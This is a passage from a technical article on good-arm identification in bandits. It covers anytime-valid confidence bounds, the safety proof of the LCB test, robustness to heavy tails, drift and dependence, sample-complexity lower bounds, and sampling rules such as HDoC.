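| Kano and colleagues, every n separately | 0.551 | 0.199 | 0.070 |
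| lil'UCB bound, ε = 0.01 | 0.638 | 0.204 | 0.065 |
| Li and Cheung, doubling blocks | 0.498 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
| Howard and colleagues, joined lines | 0.439 | 0.143 | 0.046 |
| Howard and colleagues, normal mixture | 0.430 | 0.113 | 0.038 |

A bound with a better growth rate can still be wider at realistic sample sizes. The lil'UCB bound becomes narrower than the simple bound of Kano and colleagues only after about 1,700 samples per arm. The doubling blocks lose part of their advantage at n = 10,000 because that size falls in a block whose threshold is set for 16,384 samples.

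The narrowest of the anytime-valid radii in the table doesn't have the log log n rate at all. Howard and colleagues obtain it by averaging the processes exp(λSₙ − λ²n/2) over a bell-shaped distribution of values of λ, instead of switching from one λ to the next. The average still starts at 1 and still has no upward tendency, so Ville's inequality applies to it directly. For one arm, the resulting two-sided radius is

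U(n) = √((n + ρ) log((n + ρ)/(δ²ρ))) / n.

ρ sets the sample size at which the bound is tightest relative to 1/√n. The table uses ρ = 85, which corresponds to n = 1,000. At that size, the radius is only about 10 percent wider than the radius for a single look. Relative to 1/√n, the radius grows with log n in the long run, but with these settings it stays below the joined-lines radius between about 100 and 80 million samples.

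Howard and colleagues recommend this kind of bound for most practical work. The choice of ρ need not be exact. In their example with one arm and δ = 0.05, the radius is 3.0/√n at the chosen sample size and 3.6/√n at a hundred times that size. They also show that, for sub-Gaussian noise, tightening such a bound at one sample size requires either widening it at another or raising its error probability.

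### The proof

The safety proof is short and works with any of these anytime-valid radii. Let μ̂ₐ,ₙ be the average of the first n rewards from arm a.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds μ̂ₐ,ₙ − U(n) ≤ μₐ hold for every arm a and every n together. Call this event G.
2. The test recommends an arm â only if its LCB, computed from the n rewards it has given so far, is above the baseline, so μ0 < μ̂â,ₙ − U(n).
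3. If G occurs, then μ̂â,ₙ − U(n) ≤ μâ. Combining this with the previous line gives μ0 < μâ, so the recommended arm is better than the baseline.

A harmful switch can therefore happen only if G fails, which has probability at most δ.

The first line is the only step in this argument that uses probability, and it holds for any sampling rule and any stopping rule. We can think of each arm's rewards as written in advance on a list, with each pull uncovering the next entry. The event G depends only on the lists, and the sampling rule determines only how far down each list is uncovered. The rule can favor arms that have done well so far, drop arms that have done badly, or even be designed to make the test fail, but it can't make G less likely because it can't change the entries.

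The same goes for the moment of stopping, whether the decision-maker stops because the budget has run out or because a manager checked the results on an unusually good day. Howard and colleagues prove that a bound valid at all sample sizes simultaneously is also valid at any random time, including times that nobody could have picked without knowing the later data. Even if someone read the complete record afterward, found the sample at which an arm looked best, and quoted the LCB from that point, the probability of error would still be at most δ.

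One can therefore add the test to an algorithm that has its own stopping rule. Jamieson and Nowak do this by running the algorithm at error level δ/2 and using the other δ/2 for the confidence bounds. The procedure stops as soon as either rule is met.

The proof also gives a lower bound on the improvement. Suppose arm 1 of the running example has an average of 0.52 after 200 pulls. Kano and colleagues' radius is then 0.41, so the LCB is 0.11. On the event G, arm 1 beats the baseline by at least 0.11. Selection may have inflated the average, but the bound still holds because G covers all arms and all sample sizes.

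The answer None relies on the matching upper bounds. If every arm's UCB is below μ0 and the upper bounds hold, every mean is below μ0. When there is a good arm, None can be returned wrongly only if the best arm's UCB fell below that arm's mean at some point. With the radius of Kano and colleagues, the probability of that is at most 0.41δ/K, or 0.4 percent in the running example. A decision-maker who never needs the answer None can allocate all of δ to the lower bounds.

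The decision-maker can still break the guarantee by leaving inconvenient rewards out of the lists, because the average is then no longer an average of the first n entries. When the exploration phase of Li and Cheung's algorithm nominates an arm, the reward that pushed the arm's LCB above the baseline would keep it there at the start of the next exploration phase, which the analysis does not permit. Discarding that reward would invalidate the bound, so the algorithm sets it aside and returns it to the record the next time an exploration phase pulls that arm. Choosing δ, K or the radius after seeing the results also breaks the guarantee, because the shares of δ no longer add up as planned.

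### When the noise is larger than assumed

The remaining risk lies in the assumptions behind the event G, beginning with the size of the noise. Suppose the decision-maker uses the radius of Kano and colleagues for a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is σ. The nth check of an arm then fails with probability up to

(δ/(4Kn²))^(1/σ²)

instead of δ/(4Kn²). For σ = 1.2, adding these terms over all n and all five arms gives a limit of about 25 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for σ = 1. For σ = √2 ≈ 1.41, the terms are proportional to 1/n, so their sum is infinite and the proof gives no guarantee at all. The actual error probability will be lower than these sums, but there is no longer a proof that it is below δ.

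If an upper limit on σ is known, multiplying the radius by that limit fixes the problem. For rewards between a and b, σ = (b − a)/2 is always large enough, but it can be far too large. For example, if the reward is 1 when a visitor makes a purchase and 0 otherwise, and only 1 percent of visitors make one, the standard deviation is about 0.1, a fifth of the limit of 0.5.

If the radius instead used the standard deviation estimated from the data, an arm worse than the baseline could pass the test. Suppose the baseline succeeds 99.5 percent of the time and a new arm succeeds 99 percent of the time. The new arm has a 37 percent chance of succeeding on all of its first 100 pulls. If it does, its estimated standard deviation and radius are both 0, so its LCB is 1 and it passes.

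Howard and colleagues tested a less crude version of this shortcut in 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 observations each. It stayed within the permitted error rate when rewards were 1 or 0 with equal probability, but exceeded it when only 1 percent of rewards were 1. Their solution is an empirical-Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variation but adds enough width to allow for variation not yet observed. After 100 identical successes, its radius for a single arm at the 95 percent level is still about 0.15. In the hardest of their three simulated cases, where a reward of 20 appears once in a hundred observations, it was the only method that both gave narrow intervals and kept errors below the limit.

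Betting offers another way to build bounds for rewards between 0 and 1. The decision-maker starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that an arm beats the baseline. Before the ith pull, the decision-maker chooses a stake λᵢ between 0 and 1/μ0, and the reward Xᵢ then multiplies the money by

1 + λᵢ(Xᵢ − μ0).

If the arm's mean is at or below μ0, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the money ever reaches K/δ is at most δ/K. The arm passes the test if the money reaches this amount. Repeating the bet against every other possible value of the mean gives an LCB, which is the lowest value against which the money has not yet reached K/δ.

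Betting automatically needs fewer pulls when rewards vary little. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, and an arm gives a reward of 0.55 or 0.65 with equal probability. With five arms and δ = 0.05, the money has to reach 100, which takes about 49 pulls at a constant stake of 1. It takes about 990 pulls with Kano and colleagues' radius for rewards between 0 and 1, which uses only the range.

### Heavy tails

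Heavy tails are more dangerous than a misjudged standard deviation, because they may not show up in the data. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 0.5 on 999 pulls out of 1,000 and −1,000 on the remaining one, so its mean is about −0.5. With a baseline of 0 and the radius of Kano and colleagues for a standard deviation of 1, the arm passes the test after 126 pulls if every reward so far has been 0.5, which has an 88 percent chance of happening. Estimating the variance wouldn't help, since all 126 rewards are identical.

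No statistical method can rule out a rare disaster that has not yet happened unless we assume something about how rare or how bad it can be. Mathis and Waudby-Smith cite a classical result by Bahadur and Savage to explain why bounds that are exact at finite sample sizes need assumptions about the tails.

The repair depends on how heavy the tails are. For rewards such as exponential waiting times, Howard and colleagues add a second term to the radius, which shrinks roughly as 1/n and so matters mostly at small sample sizes. If only a bound on the variance is known, a decision-maker can use an average that clips extreme rewards, with a radius designed for it. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives bounds under weaker assumptions, with a width that scales with the estimated standard deviation. These bounds are approximate and require a large initial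 sample. For the arm with the rare loss, that would mean several thousand pulls, enough to observe a number of losses.

### Drift

An arm's mean can also change during the test, for example when a campaign loses its novelty. Howard and colleagues' bounds remain valid in that case, but they cover the average of the arm's means over all pulls so far. A decision-maker who is about to switch wants to know the arm's current mean, which can differ from that average.

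Suppose an arm has a mean of 0.6 for its first 200 pulls and −0.2 for the next 50. After 250 pulls, its average will be about 0.44, and the confidence radius from Kano and colleagues is 0.37. The lower confidence bound is therefore about 0.07, above a baseline of 0, even though the arm is now worse than the baseline.

Drift also makes it unsafe to keep the highest LCB reached so far, because that value may date from a time when the arm was better. The highest LCB can even exceed the lowest UCB, which leaves no possible value for the mean. Howard and colleagues note that drift is then the likely explanation. One commercial testing platform discards the data and starts again when this happens, but its users then go from a precise estimate to almost no information within one sample.

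Howard and colleagues prefer to report the current interval without combining it with earlier ones. A decision-maker who needs the present mean can compute the bounds from recent samples only, assigning a share of δ to each new window. This makes the bounds less precise and still assumes that the mean changes little within a window.

### Dependent samples

Ville's inequality and the maximal inequality only require that, given everything observed so far, the next reward has expected value μₐ and sub-Gaussian noise, so the proof doesn't need full independence. Earlier results may influence how variable the next reward is or which arm the decision-maker pulls next. Mathis and Waudby-Smith's large-sample bounds also allow this kind of dependence.

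Errors that persist from one sample to the next can make the radius too small. If a shop records ten purchases from each customer and they all depend on that customer's taste, 100 rewards may contain little more information than ten. In the extreme case where a customer's ten rewards are identical, the standard deviation of the average is √10 ≈ 3.2 times what the radius assumes. Even with milder dependence, where neighboring rewards have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step, the variance of a long average is three times as large as with independent rewards. This has the same effect as σ = 1.73, which is beyond the point where the sum of Kano and colleagues becomes infinite.

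The usual fix for dependent rewards is to average the rewards from each customer, or each day, and count each average as one sample. The remaining dependence between customers or days is often small enough to ignore. If correlations fade over time, the decision-maker can use widely spaced samples, or average long blocks of rewards and count each block as one sample. Randomly assigning customers to arms also helps keep a run of unusually generous customers from all going to the same arm.

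## How many samples the test costs

The confidence radius shrinks as samples accumulate, so an arm above the baseline eventually passes the LCB test. The number of samples needed depends strongly on the gap and only weakly on the error level δ. A procedure's sample complexity is the number of samples it takes before returning an answer, and most results concern its expected value.

### One good arm

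Take an arm with mean μ0 + Δ, and suppose the confidence bounds hold, so that its sample average is never more than U(n) below its mean. After n pulls,

LCB = μ̂ₙ − U(n) ≥ μ0 + Δ − 2U(n).

The arm therefore passes at the latest when twice the radius is below the gap. One radius allows for bad luck in the rewards, and the other is the margin that the test subtracts. With the radius of Kano and colleagues, 2U(n) < Δ means

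n > (8/Δ²) · (log(4K/δ) + 2 log n).

In a typical run the sample average is close to the true mean, so the arm passes once a single radius is below the gap. This changes the 8 to a 2. The right-hand side grows so slowly with n that a few rounds of trial and error solve the inequality.

For arm 1 of the running example, which has a gap of 0.5, the typical run takes 126 pulls and the guaranteed case takes 602. With a gap of 0.1, they take 4,570 and 20,694. Dividing the gap by five multiplies the number of pulls by 25 because of the Δ² term, and the log n term raises that factor to about 36 for the typical run.

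Since 2/Δ² is 8 for arm 1, its typical 126 pulls split into 8 log(1/δ) ≈ 24 for the error level, 8 log(4K) ≈ 24 for dividing δ among five arms and two kinds of bound, and 16 log n ≈ 77 for allowing the test to check the results after every sample. A better radius mostly reduces the last term. With the normal-mixture radius from the previous section, the typical number of pulls falls to 81 for a gap of 0.5 and to about 1,280 for a gap of 0.1.

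A stricter error level adds few samples by comparison. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the number of pulls arm 1 typically needs from 126 to 147. Kano and colleagues found a similarly small increase in simulations with ten arms, three of which gave a reward of 1 in 90 percent of pulls, against a baseline of 50 percent. Their algorithm certified its first good arm after 114 pulls on average at δ = 0.05 and after 131 at δ = 0.005.

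The guaranteed case is very pessimistic because it covers the worst path on which the bounds still hold. At least 95 percent of runs certify arm 1 within 222 pulls. Formulas in published proofs are even looser, since they are meant to show how the number of pulls grows. For a gap of 0.5 in the running example, a formula in the 2025 paper by Li and Cheung gives about 3,170 pulls, while solving 2U(n) < Δ directly for the same radius gives 399.

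### The least that any test can cost

Even a better-designed test could not certify arm 1 in ten pulls. The standard proof is a change-of-measure argument, which compares the probabilities of the same data under two different sets of means.

Imagine two worlds. In the first, the arm's mean is μ0 + Δ and the test should recommend it. In the second, the mean is just below μ0 and the test may recommend it with probability at most δ. If the test behaves so differently in the two worlds, the data must be able to tell them apart. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 1, one reward X changes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two worlds by

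Δ(X − μ0) − Δ²/2,

if we ignore the tiny distance between the second mean and μ0. When the arm is good, X exceeds μ0 by Δ on average, so each pull contributes Δ²/2 on average. This average contribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two reward distributions.

The test's answer is a function of the data, so it can't separate the worlds better than the data do. A test that always certifies the good arm eventually, and certifies the bad one with probability at most δ, needs a total of at least log(1/δ). Hence

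E[τ] · Δ²/2 ≥ log(1/δ), or E[τ] ≥ 2 log(1/δ)/Δ².

For arm 1 and δ = 0.05, each pull contributes 0.125 and the total must reach 3.0, which takes 24 pulls. A δ-correct procedure may also give a wrong answer in the first world with probability δ. Allowing for this error replaces log(1/δ) with (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ) and lowers the minimum to 21 pulls.

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove the bound for independent samples from almost any family of distributions and for every error level. They also show that a test can't avoid the bound by having many short runs and a few very long ones. If reducing δ never makes a test stop sooner, then with probability 1 the ratio of its stopping time to log(1/δ) doesn't settle below the same minimum as δ approaches 0.

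In the general version, each pull contributes the KL divergence between the arm's distribution and the bad distribution hardest to distinguish from it. In the earlier example, the arm's reward is 0.55 or 0.65 with equal probability, the baseline is 0.5, and rewards can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The hardest bad distribution to distinguish from this arm's gives a reward of 0 in 16 percent of pulls and one of the same two rewards in the rest. Each pull contributes about 0.18, so the minimum at an error level of 0.01 is 26 pulls. Betting with a constant stake of 1 took about 49 pulls, and the radius that uses only the range took about 990.

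As δ goes to zero, the ratio of the number of samples the LCB test typically needs to the minimum goes to 1, because log(1/δ) outgrows the other terms. The ratio falls slowly, though. At log(1/δ) = 50, an error level of about 2 in 10²², a typical run still needs 525 pulls of arm 1, compared with a minimum of 400. At δ = 0.05, the test needs about five times the minimum, so the minimum is a poor estimate of the number of samples needed at that level.

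### A test of fixed size

An experimenter who knew the gap could plan a conventional test instead. The one-sided version, as SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* describes it for clinical trials, subtracts the known value from the estimate, standardizes the difference and compares it once with a cutoff. With five arms, each gets an error level of 0.01. To certify a good arm with 95 percent probability, the test needs

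n = (2.33 + 1.64)²/Δ² ≈ 15.8/Δ².

The table gives the number of pulls of a single arm for K = 5 and δ = 0.05, using Kano and colleagues' radius for the LCB test.

| | Gap 0.5 | Gap 0.3 | Gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, 2 log(1/δ)/Δ² | 24 | 67 | 599 |
| Fixed-size test planned for the true gap | 64 | 176 | 1,578 |
| LCB test, typical run | 126 | 400 | 4,570 |
| LCB test, at least 95% of runs | 222 | 679 | 7,296 |
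| LCB test, guaranteed case | 602 | 1,873 | 20,694 |

The fixed-size test looks better in every column, but only because its planner knew the gap. If the plan assumes a gap of 0.5 and the true gap is 0.3, 64 pulls certify the arm only 53 percent of the time. If the true gap is 0.1, the rate falls to 6 percent. Adding samples until the result is significant would break the guarantee. If the true gap is 1, the fixed-size test still takes 64 pulls, while the LCB test typically stops after 25.

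For very small δ, the order reverses, and a sequential test needs fewer samples than a fixed-size test even when the planner knows the gap Δ. A fixed-size test that limits both kinds of error to δ needs about 8 log(1/δ)/Δ² samples, four times the sequential minimum, because it has to be large enough for unlucky runs and every run uses that many samples.

### The best arm sets the leading cost

With several good arms, a procedure need not recommend the same one each time. Kano and colleagues account for this in their lower bound. If there are m good arms, counting any exactly at the baseline, the expected number of samples before a procedure returns one of them satisfies

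E[τ] ≥ (log(1/(2δ)) − m) / d(μ₁, μ0),

where μ₁ is the highest mean. They prove it for rewards of 0 or 1, with d the KL divergence between two such distributions:

d(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 1, d is Δ₁²/2.

The proof applies the two-worlds argument to each good arm in turn. If the procedure recommends arm j with probability pⱼ, the expected number of pulls of arm j times its KL divergence is at least pⱼ log(1/δ) − log 2. These probabilities must add up to at least 1 − δ, which takes the fewest samples when nearly all the probability is on the best arm. The log 2 terms produce the subtraction of m.

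That subtraction makes the bound useless for moderate error levels. In the running example, m is 3 and log(1/(2δ)) is 2.3, so the bound is negative. At δ = 0.001 it gives 26 samples, compared with 55 from the simple formula for arm 1 alone. The bound does establish that, for very small δ, the number of samples needed depends to leading order only on the best arm's gap, however many other arms there are. If the task is to return several good arms, the bound adds one such term for each.

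### The price of not knowing the gap

A test that works for every positive gap must pay a little more than 1/Δ² as gaps get small. Farrell proved in 1964 that, at a fixed error level, the expected number of samples has to grow at least in proportion to

(1/Δ²) · log log(1/Δ).

Agrawal and colleagues extend the result far beyond the parametric families that Farrell studied, and their proof shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose some test needed only A/Δ² samples on average, with the same A for every gap Δ. For any particular gap, it would stop at least half the time within a window between two multiples of 1/Δ². We can then space a sequence of gaps so widely that their windows don't overlap.

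A change of measure shows that the same test, run on an arm whose mean equals the baseline, stops within each window with probability at least ¼ exp(−A). If A were the same for every window, these probabilities would eventually add up to more than δ, because there are infinitely many windows. A must therefore increase as the gap shrinks. If the kth window may use a share of δ proportional to 1/k², A has to grow like 2 log k. Since k is roughly proportional to log(1/Δ), this produces the log log term. The same division of δ among blocks of sample sizes made the anytime-valid radius wider.

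A test can still be unusually fast at a few chosen gaps. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in a list of gaps where each is smaller than the last by a factor of about e, the number of these exceptions among the first N gaps grows more slowly than any power of N. They also construct an artificial problem that doesn't require the extra samples, in which the first reward reveals the gap the arm would have if it were good, so small gaps alone don't explain the log log term.

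*lil' UCB* (2013) proves a similar result for deciding whether an arm's mean is above or below a known value. The result requires only that the error probability stay below one half, so accepting more errors within that limit does not remove the term.

In practice the factor is small, at 0.8 for a gap of 0.1, 1.9 for 0.001 and 2.6 for one in a million. Tests that match both this bound and the log(1/δ) bound have existed for decades. Robbins and Siegmund (1974), in *The Expected Sample Size of Some Tests of Power One*, approximated the number of samples such tests need, and Agrawal and colleagues cite these tests as reaching both bounds. Kano and colleagues' radius leads to a full log(1/Δ) factor instead, which accounts for most of the 4,570 pulls it requires at a gap of 0.1.

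### Why None costs more

Because None is a claim about all K arms, a procedure needs strong evidence about each of them before it can give that answer.

Suppose every arm is below the baseline. Now change one of them, arm a, so that its mean is just above. The answer None was correct before the change and is wrong after it, and only samples from arm a can reveal the difference. The two-worlds argument therefore gives a minimum for arm a alone, and the same reasoning applies to each of the other arms. The minimums add up:

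E[τ] ≥ (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ) · Σₐ 2/Δₐ².

Li and Cheung (2025) state the corresponding bound up to a constant factor and show that their algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of it.

At δ = 0.05, testing five arms that are all 0.5 below the baseline takes at least 106 samples, or about 21 per arm. With Kano and colleagues' radius, a typical run takes 630, or 126 per arm. If one of the five is only 0.1 below, a typical run takes 5,074 samples, and 90 percent of them go to that arm. A thousand arms at 0.5 below would need at least 21,200 samples, whereas certifying one good arm with the same gap needs at least 21, however many other arms there are.

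In one of Kano and colleagues' simulations, each of ten arms gave a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 was 0.55 for three arms and 0.45 for the other seven, and the baseline was 0.5. Over 1,000 runs at δ = 0.05, the fastest of three sampling rules certified its first good arm after an average of 7,081 pulls. Classifying all ten arms took about 46,000 pulls with any of the three rules. A good sampling rule can find a first good arm sooner, but it makes little difference to the number of pulls needed to classify every arm.

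Another of their problems used seven arms modeled on a drug trial, with one exactly at the baseline. Two of the rules certified a first good arm after about 111 pulls and a second one after about 265, but almost no run settled all seven arms within 100,000 pulls.

### Finding a good arm and certifying it

Most of the samples counted so far go toward proving that an arm is good. A procedure also has to find a good arm first, and the number of samples this takes depends on the number of arms. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) distinguishes the two as "verifiable" and "unverifiable" sample complexity. Unverifiable sample complexity is the number of samples until a procedure starts naming a correct arm and keeps doing so, while verifiable sample complexity is the number until it can declare, with the required confidence, that the arm is correct.

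A row of 1,000 positions, each holding a 1 or a 0, illustrates the difference between finding an answer and proving the assumption behind it. If all the 1s come before all the 0s, binary search finds the boundary in about ten measurements. Someone who only guesses that the row has this order can find the boundary just as quickly if the guess is right, but proving it right requires measuring all 1,000 positions.

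With bandits, the saving comes from there being many good arms. If m of n arms are good, a random selection of n/m arms contains at least one of them about 63 percent of the time or more, so the procedure can ignore the rest. The cost of finding should therefore scale with n/m instead of n. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson prove a lower bound of this form. When m arms are Δ above the baseline and the others are exactly at it, identifying k of the good ones takes on the order of

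k · (n/m) / Δ²

samples, averaged over all orderings of the arms. The constant in their bound is only 1/64. For 1,000 arms with ten good ones and a gap of 0.5, it guarantees just six samples, so the bound is informative about scaling but not about actual numbers.

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson's main experiment uses a cartoon caption contest run by *The New Yorker*. The 9,061 arms are captions, a pull is a reader's vote of funny or not funny, and each caption's true mean is its average from the contest, where captions received about 155 votes each. The task was to find a caption within ε of the funniest one. They compared LUCB, an established algorithm that can certify its answer, with their own version, which concentrates on smaller random groups of arms. In simulations of 3 million votes, their version settled on captions within ε of the best after several orders of magnitude fewer votes than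 LUCB, for a wide range of ε. LUCB needed several million votes to certify an answer even for ε ≈ 0.32, a tolerance loose enough to allow captions that are not very funny.

That certificate takes an enormous number of votes because it requires a comparison with an unknown best caption. Any caption without votes might be the funniest, so the algorithm has to sample all of them. A known baseline removes this requirement. If a caption's mean were 0.32 above a known baseline, the LCB test would typically certify it after about 112 votes, even with δ = 0.05 shared among all 9,061 captions. With a baseline, finding a caption that beats it can take far more votes than certifying one, the reverse of what happened in the contest.

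Thresholds are common in genetics, where researchers look for genes whose effect exceeds a certain level. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson simulated a screen of 13,071 fruit-fly genes, based on a study that had taken about 38,000 measurements, about three per gene. Their algorithm again made its first discoveries much sooner than one designed to find all the relevant genes.

### One bound for both costs

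In their 2026 paper, Li and Cheung combine finding and certifying in a single lower bound. Number the arms from the highest mean to the lowest, let m be the number strictly above the baseline, and for each j up to m define

H(j) = (1/j) · Σₐ 1 / max{(μⱼ − μₐ)², (μₐ − μ0)²},

where the sum runs over all K arms. For every δ-correct procedure there is an order of the arms in which its expected number of samples is at least a constant times

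min over j ≤ m of [ log(1/δ)/Δⱼ² + H(j)/log²(m + 1) ].

The order matters because a procedure that always starts with arm 1 would be lucky whenever arm 1 happened to be the best.

The agent looks for one of the j best arms, so a smaller j means a more ambitious search. Li and Cheung explain j with an agent that knows which value gives the lowest total. The agent picks about K/j arms at random, which probably include one of the j best. It then uses about H(j) pulls to find that arm with low confidence, and about log(1/δ)/Δⱼ² more to certify it. With a smaller j, the gap is larger and certifying the arm takes fewer pulls, but finding it may take more.

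The proof turns this into an optimization problem. Let pⱼ be the probability that the procedure recommends arm j after giving it enough pulls for a certificate. These probabilities must add up to at least one half. The expected number of pulls needed to certify arm j is proportional to pⱼ.

It also requires the procedure to use samples for searching. If arms j and a were swapped, a procedure that doesn't favor any label could not detect the swap until it had pulled the two arms often enough, so before that point it must give a fair share of pulls to arm a. The number of search samples for arm j is also proportional to pⱼ, up to a logarithmic factor. A procedure that spreads its recommendations evenly over j arms has pⱼ ≈ 1/j, which gives the 1/j in H(j).

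If 500 of 1,000 arms are 0.5 above the baseline and the other 500 are exactly at it, every term in the sum is 1/0.5² = 4, so H(1) = 4,000 and H(500) = 4,000/500 = 8. Certifying any of the good arms takes the same number of samples, so it is best to accept all 500. Li and Cheung's 2025 upper bound on the number of samples included H(1), which suggested that this problem would take thousands of samples even though half the arms are good. They left open whether the bound could be improved, and the 2026 paper shows that it can.

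Now suppose one arm is 0.5 above the baseline, 499 are 0.3 above it and 500 are at it. With δ = 10⁻⁸ and without constants or logarithmic factors, the costs are:

| Target | Certifying, log(1/δ)/Δⱼ² | Finding, H(j) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single best arm (j = 1) | 74 | 7,548 | 7,622 |
| Any arm above the baseline (j = 500) | 205 | 22 | 227 |

Looking for the best arm would be a poor use of samples here, even though its gap sets the minimum sample count as δ goes to zero. The exact saving is uncertain because the theory determines the number of samples needed only up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound divides H(j) by log²(m + 1), about 39 in this case, which changes the totals to 269 and 205. The best known algorithm has extra logarithmic factors that increase the number it needs.

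The bound also requires δ to be smaller than both 10⁻⁸ and 1/(64m²), and the second limit is stricter only when there are more than 1,250 good arms. Li and Cheung need this condition to rule out procedures that satisfy the guarantee by recommending a random arm without pulling any. The condition excludes the error levels most people use, including the 0.05 of the running example. The proof loses a factor of 3,200, so the bound is more useful for comparing problems than for planning the size of an experiment.

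### When the number of samples is fixed

Many decision-makers can take only a fixed number of samples. The LCB test remains safe under any such limit, but a good arm may not pass before the samples run out.

Suppose the running example has a budget of 500 samples, with 100 for each of the five arms. Kano and colleagues' radius is then 0.55, which is larger than arm 1's gap. At its last look, arm 1 has a 30 percent chance of passing, and arm 2 has less than a 1 percent chance. Earlier looks raise these chances slightly, but in most runs the decision-maker keeps the baseline even though arm 1 is better by 0.5. If 300 of the samples go to arm 1 instead, its chance of passing is above 99 percent, so on a limited budget, whether a better arm passes depends on how the samples are divided.

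Someone who is certain to use the whole budget and look at the data only once, at the end, can use the narrower single-look radius. With 100 samples per arm and δ shared among the five lower bounds, that radius is 0.30, and arm 1 passes about 97 percent of the time.

A small sample budget is not enough for every gap, whatever the test. By the two-worlds argument, if the gap is below about 0.10, no test can give the right answer 95 percent of the time on both sides of the baseline, even with 500 samples all taken from one arm. Li and Cheung's 2025 algorithm allows for this by limiting the pulls it uses to try to certify any one candidate. When a candidate reaches the limit, the algorithm labels it "Unqualified" but keeps the samples, resumes its search and may try the same arm again later with a higher limit.

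Separate research on "thresholding bandits" fixes the sample budget and tries to classify every arm correctly as above or below the threshold. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson note that this work penalizes both kinds of mistake equally. These methods make errors as rare as the budget allows, but the error rate depends on the unknown gaps, so the decision-maker can't set a limit on the chance of a harmful switch in advance.

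## Choosing which arm to sample next

The LCB test is safe with any sampling rule, so the choice of rule mostly affects speed. In the running example, pulling only arm 1 would typically take about 126 samples, but someone who doesn't know which arm is best may use 400 samples on arm 2 or thousands on arm 3. One can keep pulling the current leader to finish certifying it, or pull other arms that may be easier to certify. Kano and colleagues call this the "exploration-exploitation dilemma of confidence".

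Most bandit research studies a different problem, in which the reward from every pull counts. Alternating between two arms with the same mean loses no reward in that setting, but it doubles the number of samples needed to certify one of them. Favoring one arm early avoids the extra samples but makes it easier to overlook a better arm that had a few bad results at the start.

### Three rules with one test

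Kano and colleagues compare three sampling rules. With each rule, the algorithm pulls every arm once, then repeatedly pulls the arm the rule selects. After each of these pulls, it outputs the arm as good if its LCB is at least the baseline and discards it if its UCB is below the baseline. The search ends when every remaining arm has a UCB below the baseline or, for 1-identification, at the first output.

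Let t be the total number of samples so far and nₐ the number from arm a. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 1, the rules are:

- LUCB-G pulls the arm with the highest UCB, μ̂ₐ + √(2 log(4Knₐ²/δ) / nₐ).
- HDoC, short for "Hybrid algorithm for the Dilemma of Confidence", pulls the arm with the highest value of μ̂ₐ + √(2 log t / nₐ).
- APT-G pulls the arm with the smallest value of √nₐ · |μ̂ₐ − μ0|.

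APT-G comes from research on thresholding bandits. It samples the arm whose status is least clear, which makes sense for classifying every arm but not for finding one good arm. In the running example, it would give almost all its samples to arm 3.

LUCB-G and HDoC differ only in the exploration bonus, the amount they add to an arm's average. HDoC's bonus is smaller and does not depend on δ. The test makes the recommendation safe, so the bonus doesn't need to be a valid confidence bound at level δ.

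HDoC's smaller bonus saves samples on the arms that don't win. Both algorithms keep pulling such an arm as long as its bonus makes up for its lower average. With LUCB-G, the number of these pulls grows in proportion to log(1/δ) for every arm. With HDoC, it grows with log t, which is only about log log(1/δ) because t is roughly proportional to log(1/δ). A stricter error level therefore adds many samples only for the arm that HDoC certifies.

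The table shows the effect in the running example, with every sample average set equal to the true mean.

| Error level | Pulls of arm 1 | Pulls of other arms, LUCB-G | Pulls of other arms, HDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 126 | 108 | 78 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 280 | 271 | 119 |

Kano and colleagues found the same in simulations. The next table gives the number of samples taken before the first good arm passed, averaged over 1,000 runs at δ = 0.05.

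| Problem | HDoC | LUCB-G | APT-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten arms, three far above the baseline | 114 | 134 | 6,068 |
| Six arms with means from 0.1 to 0.6, baseline 0.35 | 202 | 260 | 6,891 |
| Ten arms, all 0.05 from the baseline | 7,081 | 10,333 | 44,326 |
| Placebo and four doses of an arthritis drug, one just good enough | 10,170 | 10,525 | 30,847 |
| Seven arms, one exactly at the baseline | 112 | 111 | rarely any in 100,000 |

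HDoC's advantage can disappear when the decision-maker wants several good arms. In the six-arm problem, it needed 826 samples on average to find two, with a standard deviation of 1,049. LUCB-G needed 764, with a standard deviation of 260, because it had already sampled the other arms more.

As δ goes to zero, HDoC's expected number of samples divided by log(1/δ) approaches 2/Δ₁² or less, which matches the minimum set by the best arm. At ordinary error levels, the other terms in Kano and colleagues' bound also matter. One is of order K log log(1/δ), and the bound becomes useless when the two best arms are nearly tied or when any arm is at the baseline.

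Near-ties can also slow the algorithm. Suppose ten arms all have a gap of 0.5 and equal sample averages. HDoC and LUCB-G would pull them in rotation, and each arm would need about 130 pulls before the first one passed. This would take about 1,300 samples, although 130 from any one arm would have been enough. Noise breaks such ties in practice, but Kano and colleagues acknowledge that HDoC was not designed to handle this problem.

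*Multi-Objective Good Arm Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Jiang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2025) uses a similar bonus without δ for arms with several measures of performance, each with its own threshold. The algorithm judges an arm by the measure that falls furthest short of its threshold. The main term in the number of samples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of measures. Under the paper's guarantee, a recommended arm may miss each threshold by up to a chosen tolerance ε, so a decision-maker who can't accept any shortfall should raise each threshold by ε.

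lil'HDoC, which Tsai, Tsai and Lin published in 2024, keeps HDoC's sampling rule but adds a warm-up in which it pulls every arm equally often. It also replaces the confidence radius with one based on the law of the iterated logarithm. According to Li and Cheung, its bound on the number of samples still has the same two weaknesses as HDoC's. The warm-up can also be expensive. In their simulations, the prescribed warm-up was longer than the entire run of some competing algorithms, so they shortened it to 200 pulls per arm.

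### APGAI

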